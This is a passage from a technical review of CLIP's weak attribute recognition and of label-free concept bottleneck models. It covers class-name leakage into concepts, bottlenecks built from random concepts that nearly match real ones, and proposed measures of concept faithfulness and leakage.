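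This bias towards objects does not clearly make CLIP bad at recognising attributes. Schrodi and colleagues compared how much a shared object and a shared attribute each increase the similarity between two pictures' vectors. In most of the 98 models they tested, a shared object had the larger effect, but models with a smaller bias weren't clearly better at recognising attributes. Models that were better at recognising objects tended to be better at attributes too. More detailed captions don't reliably help either. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that performance dropped when researchers replaced all of CLIP's original captions with more detailed ones written by a model.

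Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap between image and text vectors to the same cause. If the image encoder can't know which details the caption will mention, it can't match the caption exactly, and training reduces the loss by pushing images and texts apart. When the digit captions mentioned every feature, training closed the gap. Mager and colleagues attribute the gap to the training rule, but this result suggests that the rule produces a gap only when captions leave out details. The gap is a poor explanation for why objects drive the scores, because a shift that affects all texts equally cancels out when CLIP compares them. Schrodi and colleagues could close the gap in trained models by setting a few numbers in each vector to zero, but this lowered accuracy.

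The claim about batches has better support for the pairing of attributes with objects than for the attributes themselves. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of captions in two standard collections and tested how well models matched them with their pictures. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original captions, so they could find the right caption without information about which adjective went with which noun. But the shuffled captions still contained the adjectives. None of these studies deleted them, which would be necessary to show that CLIP rarely needs them at all.

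Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, puts a bound on how much training rewards correct pairing. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a wrong caption contains the same objects and attributes as the right one, paired differently. With one wrong caption per picture, a model that ignores pairing has a training loss at most about

$$\pi \ln 2$$

higher than a model that gets it right, provided that all other wrong captions are easy to reject. If one wrong caption in a million is such a swap, the possible gain is 0.0000007, while guessing between two captions costs 0.69. The real incentive is larger, because CLIP compares each picture with 32,767 wrong captions at once. At one in a million, about 3% of batches would contain a swap for a given picture. Lo assumes that swaps are very rare on the web but doesn't count them.

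Adding swapped captions to the training helps, as expected if their rarity is the problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further with swapped captions as wrong answers, and accuracy on their attribute test rose from 62% to 71%. On shapes, the matrix of Koishigarina and colleagues worked about equally well with or without deliberately swapped captions in its training, probably because so few different captions are possible that swaps turn up by chance. On photographs, it improved accuracy by six points with them and one point without. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that training on the separate noun phrases of a caption also improves pairing.

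The claim about where attribute vectors point matters most for concept scores, but it has the least direct evidence. In the simple model of the lemon test, purple scores higher than yellow only if $c$ is above zero, meaning that colours and their usual objects share part of their direction. The within-class test is also consistent with this claim, because "long tail" scored as high on orioles without a visible tail as on those with one. But both are inferences from scores. None of these studies took the text vector for "purple" or "long tail", measured how far it points towards eggplants or orioles, and checked whether that component accounts for the errors.

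The colour tests also don't show how well CLIP detects small features. The colour of an entirely red lemon on a plain background is about as easy to detect as an attribute can be, so CLIP's success there is little evidence that it can detect the length of a tail. For small features, the two failures are hard to tell apart. If CLIP gives a high score for "long tail" to a bird with a short one, it may have missed the tail and responded to the species, or it may have responded to something long elsewhere in the picture.

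### Whether separate encoders can do better

Scoring a picture with two separate encoders doesn't make the pairing errors inevitable. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) suggested a basic conflict between recognising attributes and pairing them with objects in CLIP's kind of vector space. Lo proves that some vectors can do both, so any proof of impossibility needs further assumptions. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes, most of them coded as symbols instead of pixels, and tested them on objects with new combinations of features. With 125,000 possible objects, pairing accuracy went from below chance to almost perfect when the share of objects seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. This shows that the two-encoder design can support correct pairing, but web captions are far less systematic than the training data in these tests, so more of them may not bring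 the same improvement.

Even in 2022, models that process image and text together did better than CLIP on the lemon test. OFA, which was trained to generate text and doesn't compare the outputs of separate image and text encoders, chose the right object's colour 85.5% of the time and the other object's 7.8%. The part of BLIP that works like CLIP was right 8.6% of the time, and nine versions of CLIP with image encoders of different sizes scored between 1% and 12%.

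## How class names enter concept bottlenecks built without labels

Concept bottlenecks that use CLIP scores instead of human labels may inherit CLIP's tendency to track an object's class more closely than its attributes. Their designers usually try to keep class names off the concept list, but the names still influence the bottleneck, because a language model writes the concepts from them and because CLIP's vector for a phrase like "long, curly hair" may point partly towards poodles. Some recent designs also connect concepts to classes by comparing their texts.

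### Two ways to build one

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the first concept bottleneck that covers all of ImageNet. Their method, Label-Free CBM (for "concept bottleneck model"), has four steps:

1. Ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Filter the answers.
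3. Add a layer of units to an existing image network, one unit per concept, and train each unit to rise and fall with CLIP's scores for its concept.
4. Train a linear layer to predict the class from the units, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

LaBo, the method from *Language in a Bottle*, uses the CLIP scores directly. It collects 500 GPT-3 sentences about each class, and a second language model cuts them into short phrases. LaBo then selects up to 50 phrases per class.

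| | Label-Free CBM | LaBo |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Delete phrases over 30 characters | No fixed limit |
| Class names | Delete phrases with a similarity above 0.85 to any class name | Replace an exact class name with a broader word; delete phrases that contain all its words in another order |
| Duplicates | Delete phrases with a similarity above 0.9 to another concept | Prefer a varied selection |
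| Concept value | Output of a unit trained to copy CLIP's scores | CLIP score |

Label-Free CBM measures similarity with both CLIP's text encoder and a separate sentence encoder. It also deletes concepts whose five highest CLIP scores average below a cut-off of 0.25 to 0.28, depending on the dataset. A last filter deletes units whose agreement with CLIP's scores is below 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1.

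These last two filters rely on CLIP being right. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the cut-off removed "legs" and "long legs" as absent from the data, although the classes include horses and deer. The agreement filter checks only whether a unit matches CLIP, so a unit can pass even if neither matches the picture.

Both methods are nearly as accurate as ordinary classifiers. Label-Free CBM reached 71.95% on ImageNet, compared with 76.13% for the network it is built on. LaBo averaged 85.72% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors. Researchers still use the Label-Free CBM procedure. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies it to chest X-rays with looser limits (50 characters and a similarity of 0.9), and *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) builds on it.

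### What the filters catch and what they miss

Oikarinen and colleagues filter out class names because including them "would defeat the purpose of an explanation". When they trained a CIFAR-10 model without any filters, its three largest weights for "automobile" were on the concepts "cars", "car" and "a car". With the filters, the largest weights were on four wheels and a steering wheel, which is a better explanation.

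Filtering still misses near-synonyms of class names. "A poodle" remained on the concept list for ImageNet, which has the class "miniature poodle", and "a laundry basket" was among the most active concepts for a picture of a hamper. LaBo's filter only matches words, so it kept "member of the daisy family", which became one of the three most heavily weighted concepts for the Barbeton daisy. *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* (Zang, Yun et al., 2024) reports that people who checked samples of LaBo's concepts for class names judged only 65.5% to be independent of the class. They may have counted partial names and synonyms as class names, since LaBo removes exact names.

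Another of the top three concepts for the Barbeton daisy was "named after the city of barberton", which no photograph can show. *Language in a Bottle* acknowledges that GPT-3's knowledge of flowers is largely non-visual. Even so, LaBo classified 99.35% of the flowers correctly when trained on all the available pictures, almost the same as the linear classifier (99.45%). Some of LaBo's flower concepts describe visible features, but if the score for the Barberton phrase helps at all, it must be because CLIP associates the phrase with the flower or its usual surroundings.

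Averaged over the 11 datasets, annotators accepted LaBo's most heavily weighted concepts as descriptions of only 24% of the pictures they saw of the corresponding classes. Low-resolution pictures and unfamiliar words explain part of this, but the classifier evidently doesn't need concepts that people would accept as descriptions.

The class-name filter hardly affects accuracy. Without it, Label-Free CBM had 291 more ImageNet concepts and scored 71.93% instead of 71.89%. Putting the class names back into LaBo's concepts raised accuracy on five datasets by 0.03 to 1.8 points. The descriptions may be good enough without the names, or the remaining concepts may already contain the information the names would add.

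Label-Free CBM gets class information from its backbone network as well as from CLIP. The backbone of its ImageNet model had already learned to classify ImageNet, and the backbone of its bird model had learned to classify the same 200 species. Each concept unit is a weighted sum of features the backbone learned for telling those classes apart.

### Splitting a concept's score in two

Let $u$ be the direction of a class prompt's vector and $r$ a direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. CLIP's vector for a concept can then be written as $t = \alpha u + \beta r$, and its score for an image vector $x$ is

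$$x \cdot t = \alpha\,(x \cdot u) + \beta\,(x \cdot r)$$

The first term is the class-prompt score multiplied by $\alpha$. Only the second term can add anything that the class prompt doesn't already provide.

Suppose that $u$ is the direction for "crow" and that "black wings" has the vector $t = 0.8u + 0.6r$. These numbers are invented for illustration. A white crow might score 0.30 on $u$ and 0 on $r$, while a gull with black wings scores 0.15 on $u$ and 0.05 on $r$. Their scores for "black wings" are

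$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.24, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.15 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.15$$

The white crow scores higher, although only the gull has black wings. The gull would need 0.20 on $r$, four times what it has, to match the crow's score. An ordinary crow with 0.30 on $u$ and 0.05 on $r$ would score 0.27, which is 0.03 more than the white one. If the differences on $r$ were smaller still, all crows would score nearly the same, as Kazmierczak and colleagues found in their within-class test.

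A cosine of 0.8 with the class name is also below Label-Free CBM's limit of 0.85. And the filter checks concepts one at a time, whereas the final layer adds them up. Take 30 phrases, about as many as the final layer uses for a class, and suppose that each has a cosine of only 0.6 with the class prompt. If their remainders are at right angles to one another, the average of the 30 vectors has a cosine with the class prompt of

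$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64/30}} \approx 0.97$$

So 30 phrases that each pass the filter could together rebuild a class name that the filter would delete. Real phrases about one class overlap more than this, so they would rebuild it less accurately.

LaBo's selection step may favour concepts with a large class part. For each phrase, LaBo averages the CLIP scores over the training pictures of every class and converts these averages into shares $p_y$ that add up to 1. It then prefers phrases with a high value of

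$$D = \sum_y p_y \ln p_y$$

which is highest when the scores are concentrated on a few classes. That happens if only a few classes have the attribute, but also if the phrase's vector points strongly towards one class.

LaBo's full selection method, which also rewards variety, raised average accuracy from 85.06% with randomly chosen phrases to 85.71%. But when annotators checked each concept's ten highest-scoring pictures, the share they accepted fell from 22.5% to 14.1%. *Language in a Bottle* suggests that the selected concepts are more specific and therefore harder for CLIP to match. A large class part could also lower the share, because the top pictures would then show the expected class whether or not the phrase was true of them.

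### What researchers have measured

Zang and colleagues call the class name a shortcut because the name alone can make a prompt like "California Gull, which has gray back and wings" match a photograph of the gull. They tested this on nine datasets with ViT-L/14. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt | ImageNet | Birds | Average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 71.6 | 63.1 | 75.9 |
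| Class name with GPT-3's descriptors | 75.0 | 63.5 | 76.8 |
| Class name with shuffled descriptors | 70.1 | 62.1 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3's descriptors only | 22.1 | 5.3 | 16.8 |

The earlier tests with random words and without class names showed the same pattern. But most bottleneck concepts don't contain the class name, and the table can't show how strongly "gray back and wings" alone indicates gulls.

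Zang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CLIP does learn visual concepts, and they blame some of the earlier failures on poor prompts such as "crested head pattern". Their method extracts objects from three million web captions and uses a language model to list each object's attributes. It keeps an attribute if CLIP's scores for it help predict which captions mention an object listed with that attribute. On birds, a bottleneck built from the selected concepts reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 68.5% for one built from a random selection of the language model's concepts. Raters accepted 67.3% of its top-weighted concepts as describing the picture, compared with 24.2% for the random selection.

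This is good evidence that the choice of phrases matters, but weaker evidence that CLIP detects the features. The selection rule favours phrases whose scores rise for objects that usually have the attribute, and scores that depend largely on an object's class would also rise this way. The raters saw only pictures that the model had classified correctly, and a phrase that is true of a species will fit most pictures of it. In an optional further step, Zang and colleagues adjust CLIP so that the concept scores, combined with a fixed list of each class's attributes, reproduce CLIP's class predictions, which could make the scores follow the class even more closely.

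They also replaced the CLIP scores in the trained bird bottleneck with the attributes that a language model assigns to each species. Accuracy was 44.6%, about half of what the same selection achieved with CLIP's scores. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes a similar pattern in earlier research and infers that the classifier was using irrelevant concepts. The scores may well contain class information that the attributes lack. But a classifier trained on continuous scores might do badly when given attributes coded as zeros and ones, even if the scores measured those attributes well.

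Other studies come close to measuring the class part:

- *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) removed 200 bird names from a model's concepts, one at a time, and checked whether accuracy fell for that species. It did not fall for every species. The paper's explanation is that some names don't identify their species well in CLIP, but other concepts might also have made up for the missing name.
- *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) did the reverse. It projected image vectors onto the main directions in which ImageNet's class names differ. This helped with classification but made it harder to recognise the time of day, so CLIP's image vectors do contain information outside the class part.
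- *Language in a Bottle* plotted the text vectors of concepts and class names. Concepts from WordNet and Wikipedia overlapped with the class names more than GPT-3's did, and the paper concludes that they are more likely to copy the names than to describe the classes.
- Debole and colleagues measure how well a classifier can predict the class from the concepts least related to it, and compare this with the true values of the same concepts. A positive gap reveals leaked class information, whatever its source.

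None of these studies separates a concept's class part from the rest and measures what each part contributes to the prediction, and no other study seems to have done so.

### Legitimate associations, and a test to separate them

A large $\alpha$ is not necessarily a fault, because a concept's association with a class partly reflects the concept's meaning. Elephants have trunks, so a text vector for "trunk" should point somewhat towards elephants. The class prompt for "cardinal" probably includes some redness, so removing its direction from "red plumage" would also remove evidence about colour.

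Inferring a hidden feature from the species can also be reasonable, but the inferred feature can't then be a reason for choosing the species. If "long tail" scores high because CLIP has recognised an oriole, citing the long tail to explain the prediction "oriole" is circular. This is the same problem as explaining "automobile" with "cars", but harder to notice.

A direct test could separate these cases as follows:

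1. Take a dataset with attribute labels for individual pictures and fewer classes than CLIP's vectors have numbers, such as the 200 bird species. With ImageNet's 1,000 class prompts and vectors of 512 numbers, the class directions could fill the whole space and leave no remainder.
2. Subtract the average text vector from every text, to remove the part that all texts share.
3. Measure how strongly each concept's scores correlate with the class-prompt scores across pictures.
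4. Remove from each concept vector everything that lies along the class prompts, and retrain the final layer. As a control, do the same with the names of 200 unrelated objects.
5. Repeat the within-class test with the remaining scores.

If removing the species names lowered class accuracy much more than removing the unrelated names did, but left detection within species unchanged, then the bottleneck would have been using its concepts largely as substitutes for class names. If detection also fell, the class part must have contained real evidence of the attributes. Class accuracy alone couldn't distinguish these two cases, because removing real evidence of black wings would also make crows harder to recognise.

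### Bottlenecks that compare concepts with class names

Some methods skip the training of a final layer and use the similarity between texts to connect concepts to classes. Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with about five million phrases from image captions. For each picture, they retrieve the 2,048 phrases with the highest CLIP scores and look for a small weighted combination of their vectors that approximates the image vector. They then choose the class whose prompt is closest to this combination. If phrase $k$ has weight $w_k$ and vector $t_k$, and $u_c$ is the vector of the prompt for class $c$, the class score is proportional to

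$$w_1\,(t_1 \cdot u_c) + w_2\,(t_2 \cdot u_c) + \cdots$$

Each phrase's contribution is its weight in rebuilding the picture multiplied by its similarity to the class prompt. That similarity is the same for every picture. In the paper's example of a West Highland White Terrier, the most important phrases include "white wheaten dog" and, with a negative weight, "maltese dog terrier". Such phrases can appear because the method's filter against class names is optional.

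The method scored 62.70% on ImageNet, slightly above plain CLIP's 61.88%. Any combination of phrases that closely rebuilds the image vector will classify the image much as CLIP does, so this score doesn't show that the phrases are true of the image. The explanation shows which phrases approximate CLIP's vector for the image and how similar those phrases are to the class name.

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2026), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, do without CLIP and rely on class names even more. They take an existing image classifier and train a small network to convert its image features into the vector space of a text encoder. The training has one goal: the similarities between the converted image vector $z$ and the class prompts should reproduce the classifier's original class probabilities. With $c_k$ as the text vector of concept $k$, the score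 of class $y$ is

$$\sum_k (z \cdot c_k)(c_k \cdot u_y)$$

The second factor again compares only texts. But here the first factor also depends on class names, because they are the only names used in training. The training does not teach the system which pictures show claws. "Claws" can score high on a picture of a scorpion because the picture resembles the class "scorpion" and the text encoder places the two words close together.

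Sammani and colleagues use the strictest word filter of these methods. They remove class names, the individual words in those names, synonyms, broader categories and related species from a list of 20,000 common English words. Accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier was still 73.9%, compared with 76.13% for the original, so removing the words for a class evidently doesn't remove the information about it.

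The method in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* largely preserves the original classifier's predictions, but its concepts can come from the text encoder's associations rather than the classifier's reasoning, which the paper presents as preserved and counts as an advantage. The paper's supplement reports that the method linked the drake, a bird, to "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the name more strongly with the musician Drake. It linked the African grey, a parrot, to "Ethiopian" and "purple". According to the supplement, these wrong associations account for only about 0.01% of the prediction score, are much less severe with a concept list made for ImageNet, and also occur in bottlenecks that use CLIP.

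More plausible associations are harder to check. For a picture of a dumbbell, the top concept was "lift arm on the side". Sammani and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's training pictures, most of which show an arm lifting the dumbbell. But a text encoder could associate dumbbells with lifting arms from text alone, so the same concept might appear for a dumbbell lying on the floor.

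## Building bottlenecks from meaningless concepts

Removing class names from the concept list barely changed the accuracy of Label-Free CBM. Replacing the whole list with random letters often makes little difference either, because the second layer of these bottlenecks can undo what the first one did if both are linear, meaning that they only multiply numbers by weights and add them up. In that case, accurate class predictions are not evidence that the concepts have the right names.

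### Two linear layers make one

A bottleneck of this kind has a vector $t_k$ for each concept. In LaBo it is the text vector of a phrase, and in Label-Free CBM it is the list of weights that a unit has learned. The first layer scores the image vector $x$ against each of the $K$ concept vectors, and the final layer multiplies each score by a weight $w_k$ and adds up the results. For one class, this gives

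$$w_1 (x \cdot t_1) + \cdots + w_K (x \cdot t_K) = x \cdot (w_1 t_1 + \cdots + w_K t_K)$$

The right-hand side compares the image with a single vector, much as DCLIP's average does. Training sets the weights so that this vector is good at picking out the class. The concepts matter only because they limit which vectors the weights can produce, and with enough different concepts, the weights can produce any vector.

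Suppose that image vectors have just two numbers and that the best direction for telling crows from gulls is $(1,-1)$, the first number minus the second. The concept list consists of two nonsense words with the vectors $(1,2)$ and $(3,1)$. Weights of −0.8 and 0.6 give

$$-0.8\,(1,2) + 0.6\,(3,1) = (-0.8+1.8,\; -1.6+0.6) = (1,-1)$$

An image with the vector $(0.5, 0.2)$ scores 0.9 with the first word and 1.7 with the second. The weighted sum of these scores is 0.3, which equals 0.5 − 0.2. The bottleneck classifies every image exactly as the best direction would, and its explanation for this image would be that the second word counts towards "crow" and the first counts against it. Any other two words would produce the same classifications with suitable weights, unless their vectors lay on the same line.

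If image vectors have $d$ numbers, $d$ linearly independent concept vectors are enough to rebuild any linear classifier. For ViT-B/32, that means 512 concepts. LaBo's default of 50 concepts per class gives 10,000 concepts for the 200 bird species.

Vectors can be independent without being at right angles. The two above have a cosine of 0.71. But vectors that are almost parallel need very large weights. For example, $(1,1)$ and $(1,1.1)$ produce $(1,-1)$ only with weights of 21 and −20. Training takes longer to reach such weights and often penalises them, so very similar phrases do worse in practice than the algebra allows.

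### Getting by with fewer concepts

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how the error shrinks as random concepts are added. Take any linear classifier whose score for a class is $w \cdot x + b$, and approximate it with the best weighted sum of $k$ random concept scores. On average, the squared error is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\,\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k<d, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ for } k \ge d$$

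Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the image vectors along the direction where they vary most. For 512-dimensional vectors, 256 random concepts halve this limit and 512 reduce it to zero.

The limit is often pessimistic, because image vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that if the image vectors lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, $m$ random concepts recover them exactly. A classifier also doesn't need exact scores, as long as the correct class scores highest.

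Scores along random directions also roughly preserve the distances between images. Two very different images may get almost the same score along one direction by chance, but such accidents average out over many directions. Summing the squared differences in score over $K$ random directions and rescaling the sum gives an estimate of the squared distance between the two images. Its typical relative error is about $\sqrt{2/K}$, which is 18% for 64 directions and 6% for 512.

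The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees this for a whole set of images, and the number of directions it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of images. Classes far apart in the image vectors therefore stay far apart in the random scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a version of the lemma for points on a smooth curved surface, where the number of directions grows in proportion to the surface's own dimension and only with the logarithm of $d$.

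### Random words and random directions

An early report that meaningless concepts can support accurate classification came from Yan, Wang and colleagues in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023). They scored bird photographs against phrases of one to five random English words and trained a linear classifier on the scores. With 512 phrases, random words did as well as GPT-3's attributes. They lost little accuracy with 256 phrases, but accuracy dropped sharply with 64.

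Yan and colleagues suspect that this works because random text vectors are nearly at right angles, although linear independence would be enough. They also tried phrases that combine colours with the word "wings". These phrases did worse than random words when many were used, as one would expect because their vectors are nearly parallel, but better when few were used, presumably because birds do differ in wing colour.

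*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with random phrases from a list of about 500,000 words. Accuracy was 63.46% with 8 phrases, 89.78% with 64 and 92.63% with 512, compared with 94.59% for a linear classifier trained directly on the image vectors. In theory 512 phrases should match that classifier, so the two-point gap is probably because some phrases' vectors are too similar for ordinary training to use fully.

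They also compared random phrases with LaBo's concepts on five datasets, using the same number of each. All models used ViT-B/32, and the figures are percentages except in the first row.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Human actions | Birds | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 60 | 200 | 202 | 400 | 400 |
| Random phrases | 89.20 | 68.50 | 79.15 | 52.23 | 68.78 |
| LaBo's concepts | 90.93 | 70.98 | 84.62 | 65.13 | 69.86 |
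| Image vectors without concepts | 94.59 | 77.53 | 95.00 | 71.68 | 75.25 |

Real concepts add 1 to 2.5 points on the three datasets of everyday things and 13 points on birds. Bird photographs differ from one another in only a few of the ways that CLIP can represent, and a phrase about feathers is more likely to pick up those differences than one about monuments.

The gap on birds seems to conflict with the tie that Yan and colleagues found, though they used 512 phrases and up to 5,000 rounds of training, compared with 400 phrases and 200 rounds for Wang and Paschke. Longer training would give a classifier more time to build up large weights, but neither paper tests whether this explains the different results.

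Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced text concepts with random vectors, drawing each number from a normal distribution. For CIFAR-100, they scored image features from the ResNet50 version of CLIP against these vectors, which they kept fixed, and trained only the final layer. As the number of random vectors grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with the same number of real concepts, from GPT-3.5 and two other sources, did only slightly better than the random ones.

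They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the original features from the random scores. The decoder's error fell as they added vectors, so the scores kept more of the information in the features. The results were similar on birds, CIFAR-10 and a set of artificial shapes.

These results don't show that real concepts have the wrong names. Suppose a bottleneck had 512 independent units, each a perfect linear detector of its concept. The final layer could combine them into any linear classifier, so the bottleneck would be about as accurate as one built from nonsense. We should expect real concepts to tie with random words whether the names are right or wrong, so class accuracy can't be used to judge the names.

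### Adding a non-linear layer

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the collapse of two layers into one the "linearity problem" and propose a fix. They worked mainly with ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and three kinds of concept list: concepts from GPT-3, words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, and 2,500 random strings such as "gsankm". As in Label-Free CBM, each unit learned to reproduce a vision-language model's scores from the features of a separate image network. Here the vision-language model was SAIL (2025).

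The linear bottleneck scored over 85% with either random strings or Roman-law terms as its concepts. With GPT-3's concepts, it scored 87.96%, or 90.37% when its final layer also learned to imitate an ordinary linear classifier. That classifier scored 91.30%. In one example, the five concepts listed for a picture were "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle".

Tapli and colleagues then replaced the first layer with two linear layers separated by a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. The ReLU prevents the two layers from merging into one. Switching from relevant to irrelevant concepts now lowered accuracy by about 25 points, and results with irrelevant concepts varied much more from run to run. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the new design forces predictions to pass through the concepts.

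Accuracy does depend on the concept list in this design, but the conclusion doesn't follow. With relevant concepts the non-linear model scored about 85%, so a drop of 25 points leaves about 60%, where guessing would give 1%. The algebra also raises a doubt that the paper doesn't address. Write $h$ for the numbers that come out of the ReLU. The concept scores are a linear function of $h$, and the class scores are a linear function of the concept scores, so these last two layers still merge into one:

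$$W_f\,(W_2\,h) = (W_f W_2)\,h$$

Here $W_2$ computes the concept scores from $h$, and $W_f$ computes the class scores from the concept scores. The final classifier can again use the concept scores as arbitrary combinations, this time of the unnamed numbers in $h$.

The concept list probably affects accuracy because $h$ learns to reproduce the list's scores. To reproduce SAIL's scores for animal parts and tools, the network has to extract features that also help classify animals and tools. It may learn less from reproducing scores for random strings. If so, the 25 points measure how useful a list is for training, and are weak evidence of whether each unit detects what its name describes.

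Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that random concepts still allow full recovery of the features even after an invertible non-linear function, such as tanh, is applied to the concept scores, if the final classifier is flexible enough to reverse the function.

### Limiting the concepts behind each decision

Srivastava and colleagues conclude from their theorem that researchers should compare bottlenecks only at the same small number of concepts per class. They measure this with the number of effective concepts, which is the number of non-zero weights in the final layer divided by the number of classes. They recommend a value of five, so that a user can inspect every concept behind a decision.

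They also show that listing the five most important concepts of an ordinary bottleneck often leaves out others that affect the prediction. When they deleted all but the five largest weights per class in bird models, 49% of Label-Free CBM's predictions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's.

The next table shows percentage accuracy with five concepts per class. The random units have fixed random weights. VLG-CBM, the researchers' own method, trains its units on labels from an object detector.

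| Image network and dataset | Random units | Label-Free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| CLIP, birds | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| Trained on ImageNet, ImageNet | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| Trained on birds, birds | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |

With CLIP as the image network, the limit works as intended, and random units fall well behind on most datasets. The limit fails in the last row, where random units beat Label-Free CBM by 15 points. The image network in that row had already learned to classify the same 200 species, so its features separate them well in many directions. Training the final layer can then select, from 512 random units, the five that happen to suit each species best. These five can differ between species, so a limit per class does not stop the model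 from using all 512.

Wang and Paschke limit the concepts in another way, by arranging the classes in a tree. A CIFAR-10 picture might first be sorted into "animal" or "vehicle", then into a smaller group, and each branching point has its own short list of concepts. With 60 random phrases in total, the tree scored 76.46%, compared with 89.20% for an ordinary bottleneck. With 60 real concepts, the tree scored 91.59%. The tree does worse with random phrases because each branching point has only a few of them. When Wang and Paschke gave every branching point as many random phrases as the ordinary bottleneck had in total, the two models scored about the same.

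They propose measuring how much a model relies on meaning by its relative gain over random phrases. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 19.8% for the tree and 1.9% for LaBo. Nearly all of that difference comes from the tree's poor results with random phrases, since the two methods were within a point of each other with real concepts.

A large gain also doesn't guarantee correct explanations. The tree correctly recognised a photograph of a weightlifter performing a "clean and jerk", but one of its top concepts was "child-sized cleaning tool", perhaps because the class name contains the word "clean". It also listed "orange streaks" for a picture of a Belted Kingfisher that shows none.

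The measures used in these remedies can show that a set of concepts carries useful information about the classes, but they can't show that any one unit detects what it is named after. If someone swapped the names of two units in a finished bottleneck, so that the unit for "red beak" now read "long tail" and vice versa, the bottleneck's accuracy, its gain over random phrases and its number of effective concepts would all stay the same.

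### Checking the concept list before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't depend on class accuracy. It assumes that a good list explains each picture with a few strongly matching concepts, while an irrelevant list matches everything weakly. They standardise the concept scores, keep the 100 highest for each picture, and convert these into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1. They then compute the entropy

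$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{100} p_k \ln p_k$$

which is 0 if one concept has the whole share and $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$ if all 100 are equal. The table shows the average over pictures.

| Dataset and concept list | SAIL | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100, GPT-3's concepts | 3.660 | 4.479 |
| ImageNet100, Roman law | 4.504 | 4.480 |
| ImageNet100, random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 |
| Birds, human-defined attributes | 4.305 | 4.456 |
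| Birds, Roman law | 4.491 | 4.422 |
| Places, GPT-3's concepts | 3.077 | 4.482 |
| Places, Roman law | 4.505 | 4.472 |

With SAIL, the measure separates relevant from irrelevant lists on all three datasets. On ImageNet100, 39 equally strong concepts would give an entropy of 3.660, and about 90 would give 4.504.

With CLIP, relevant concepts score only 0.001 better than Roman-law terms on ImageNet100. On birds and places, the Roman-law terms score better, even though the relevant concepts for birds are attributes that people defined. The supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* reports these figures but describes a clear separation across all datasets and models. CLIP does separate real words from random strings on these datasets, which is an easier test.

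The supplement also uses the measure to prune a list of concepts, a quarter of which were random strings. Random strings made up 17.9% of the concepts removed, compared with a reported 13.7% when concepts were removed at random. Random removal should give about 25%, so these figures are hard to interpret.

Even a measure that worked with every model would, like the others, fail to detect a high score for a concept the picture doesn't show. For example, if "black wings" scored very high on a picture of a white crow, the entropy for that picture would be low.

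### Information leakage

The success of random strings is an extreme case of information leakage, in which concept scores help predict the class through information that isn't part of the concepts' meaning. A random string has no meaning, so everything it contributes to the prediction is leaked. For real concepts, part of the contribution comes from their meaning, so measuring leakage requires a comparison with the concepts' true values.

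Yan and colleagues report a suggestive comparison of this kind. A linear classifier identified bird species 47.38% of the time from human labels for 312 attributes, and 52.60% of the time from CLIP's scores for human-designed attributes. They infer that the human labels are noisier than CLIP's scores. But CLIP's scores barely agree with the labels on birds, so leaked information about the species is at least as likely an explanation. Graded scores can also carry more information than yes-or-no labels, though labels weighted by the annotators' confidence did even worse, at 43.37%.

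Some measures quantify leakage directly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two:

- **Concept-task leakage** is the extra information about the class that a concept's predicted value contains, compared with its true value. The paper averages this over all concepts.
- **Inter-concept leakage** is the same kind of excess for pairs of concepts: how much better one prediction reveals another than the true values reveal each other.

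The first measure is computed one concept at a time, so it could miss leakage that appears only when the final layer combines many concepts, as happens with random strings. A low value can also mean that a model doesn't use its concepts. One design in the paper scored near zero because it predicts the class from the image instead.

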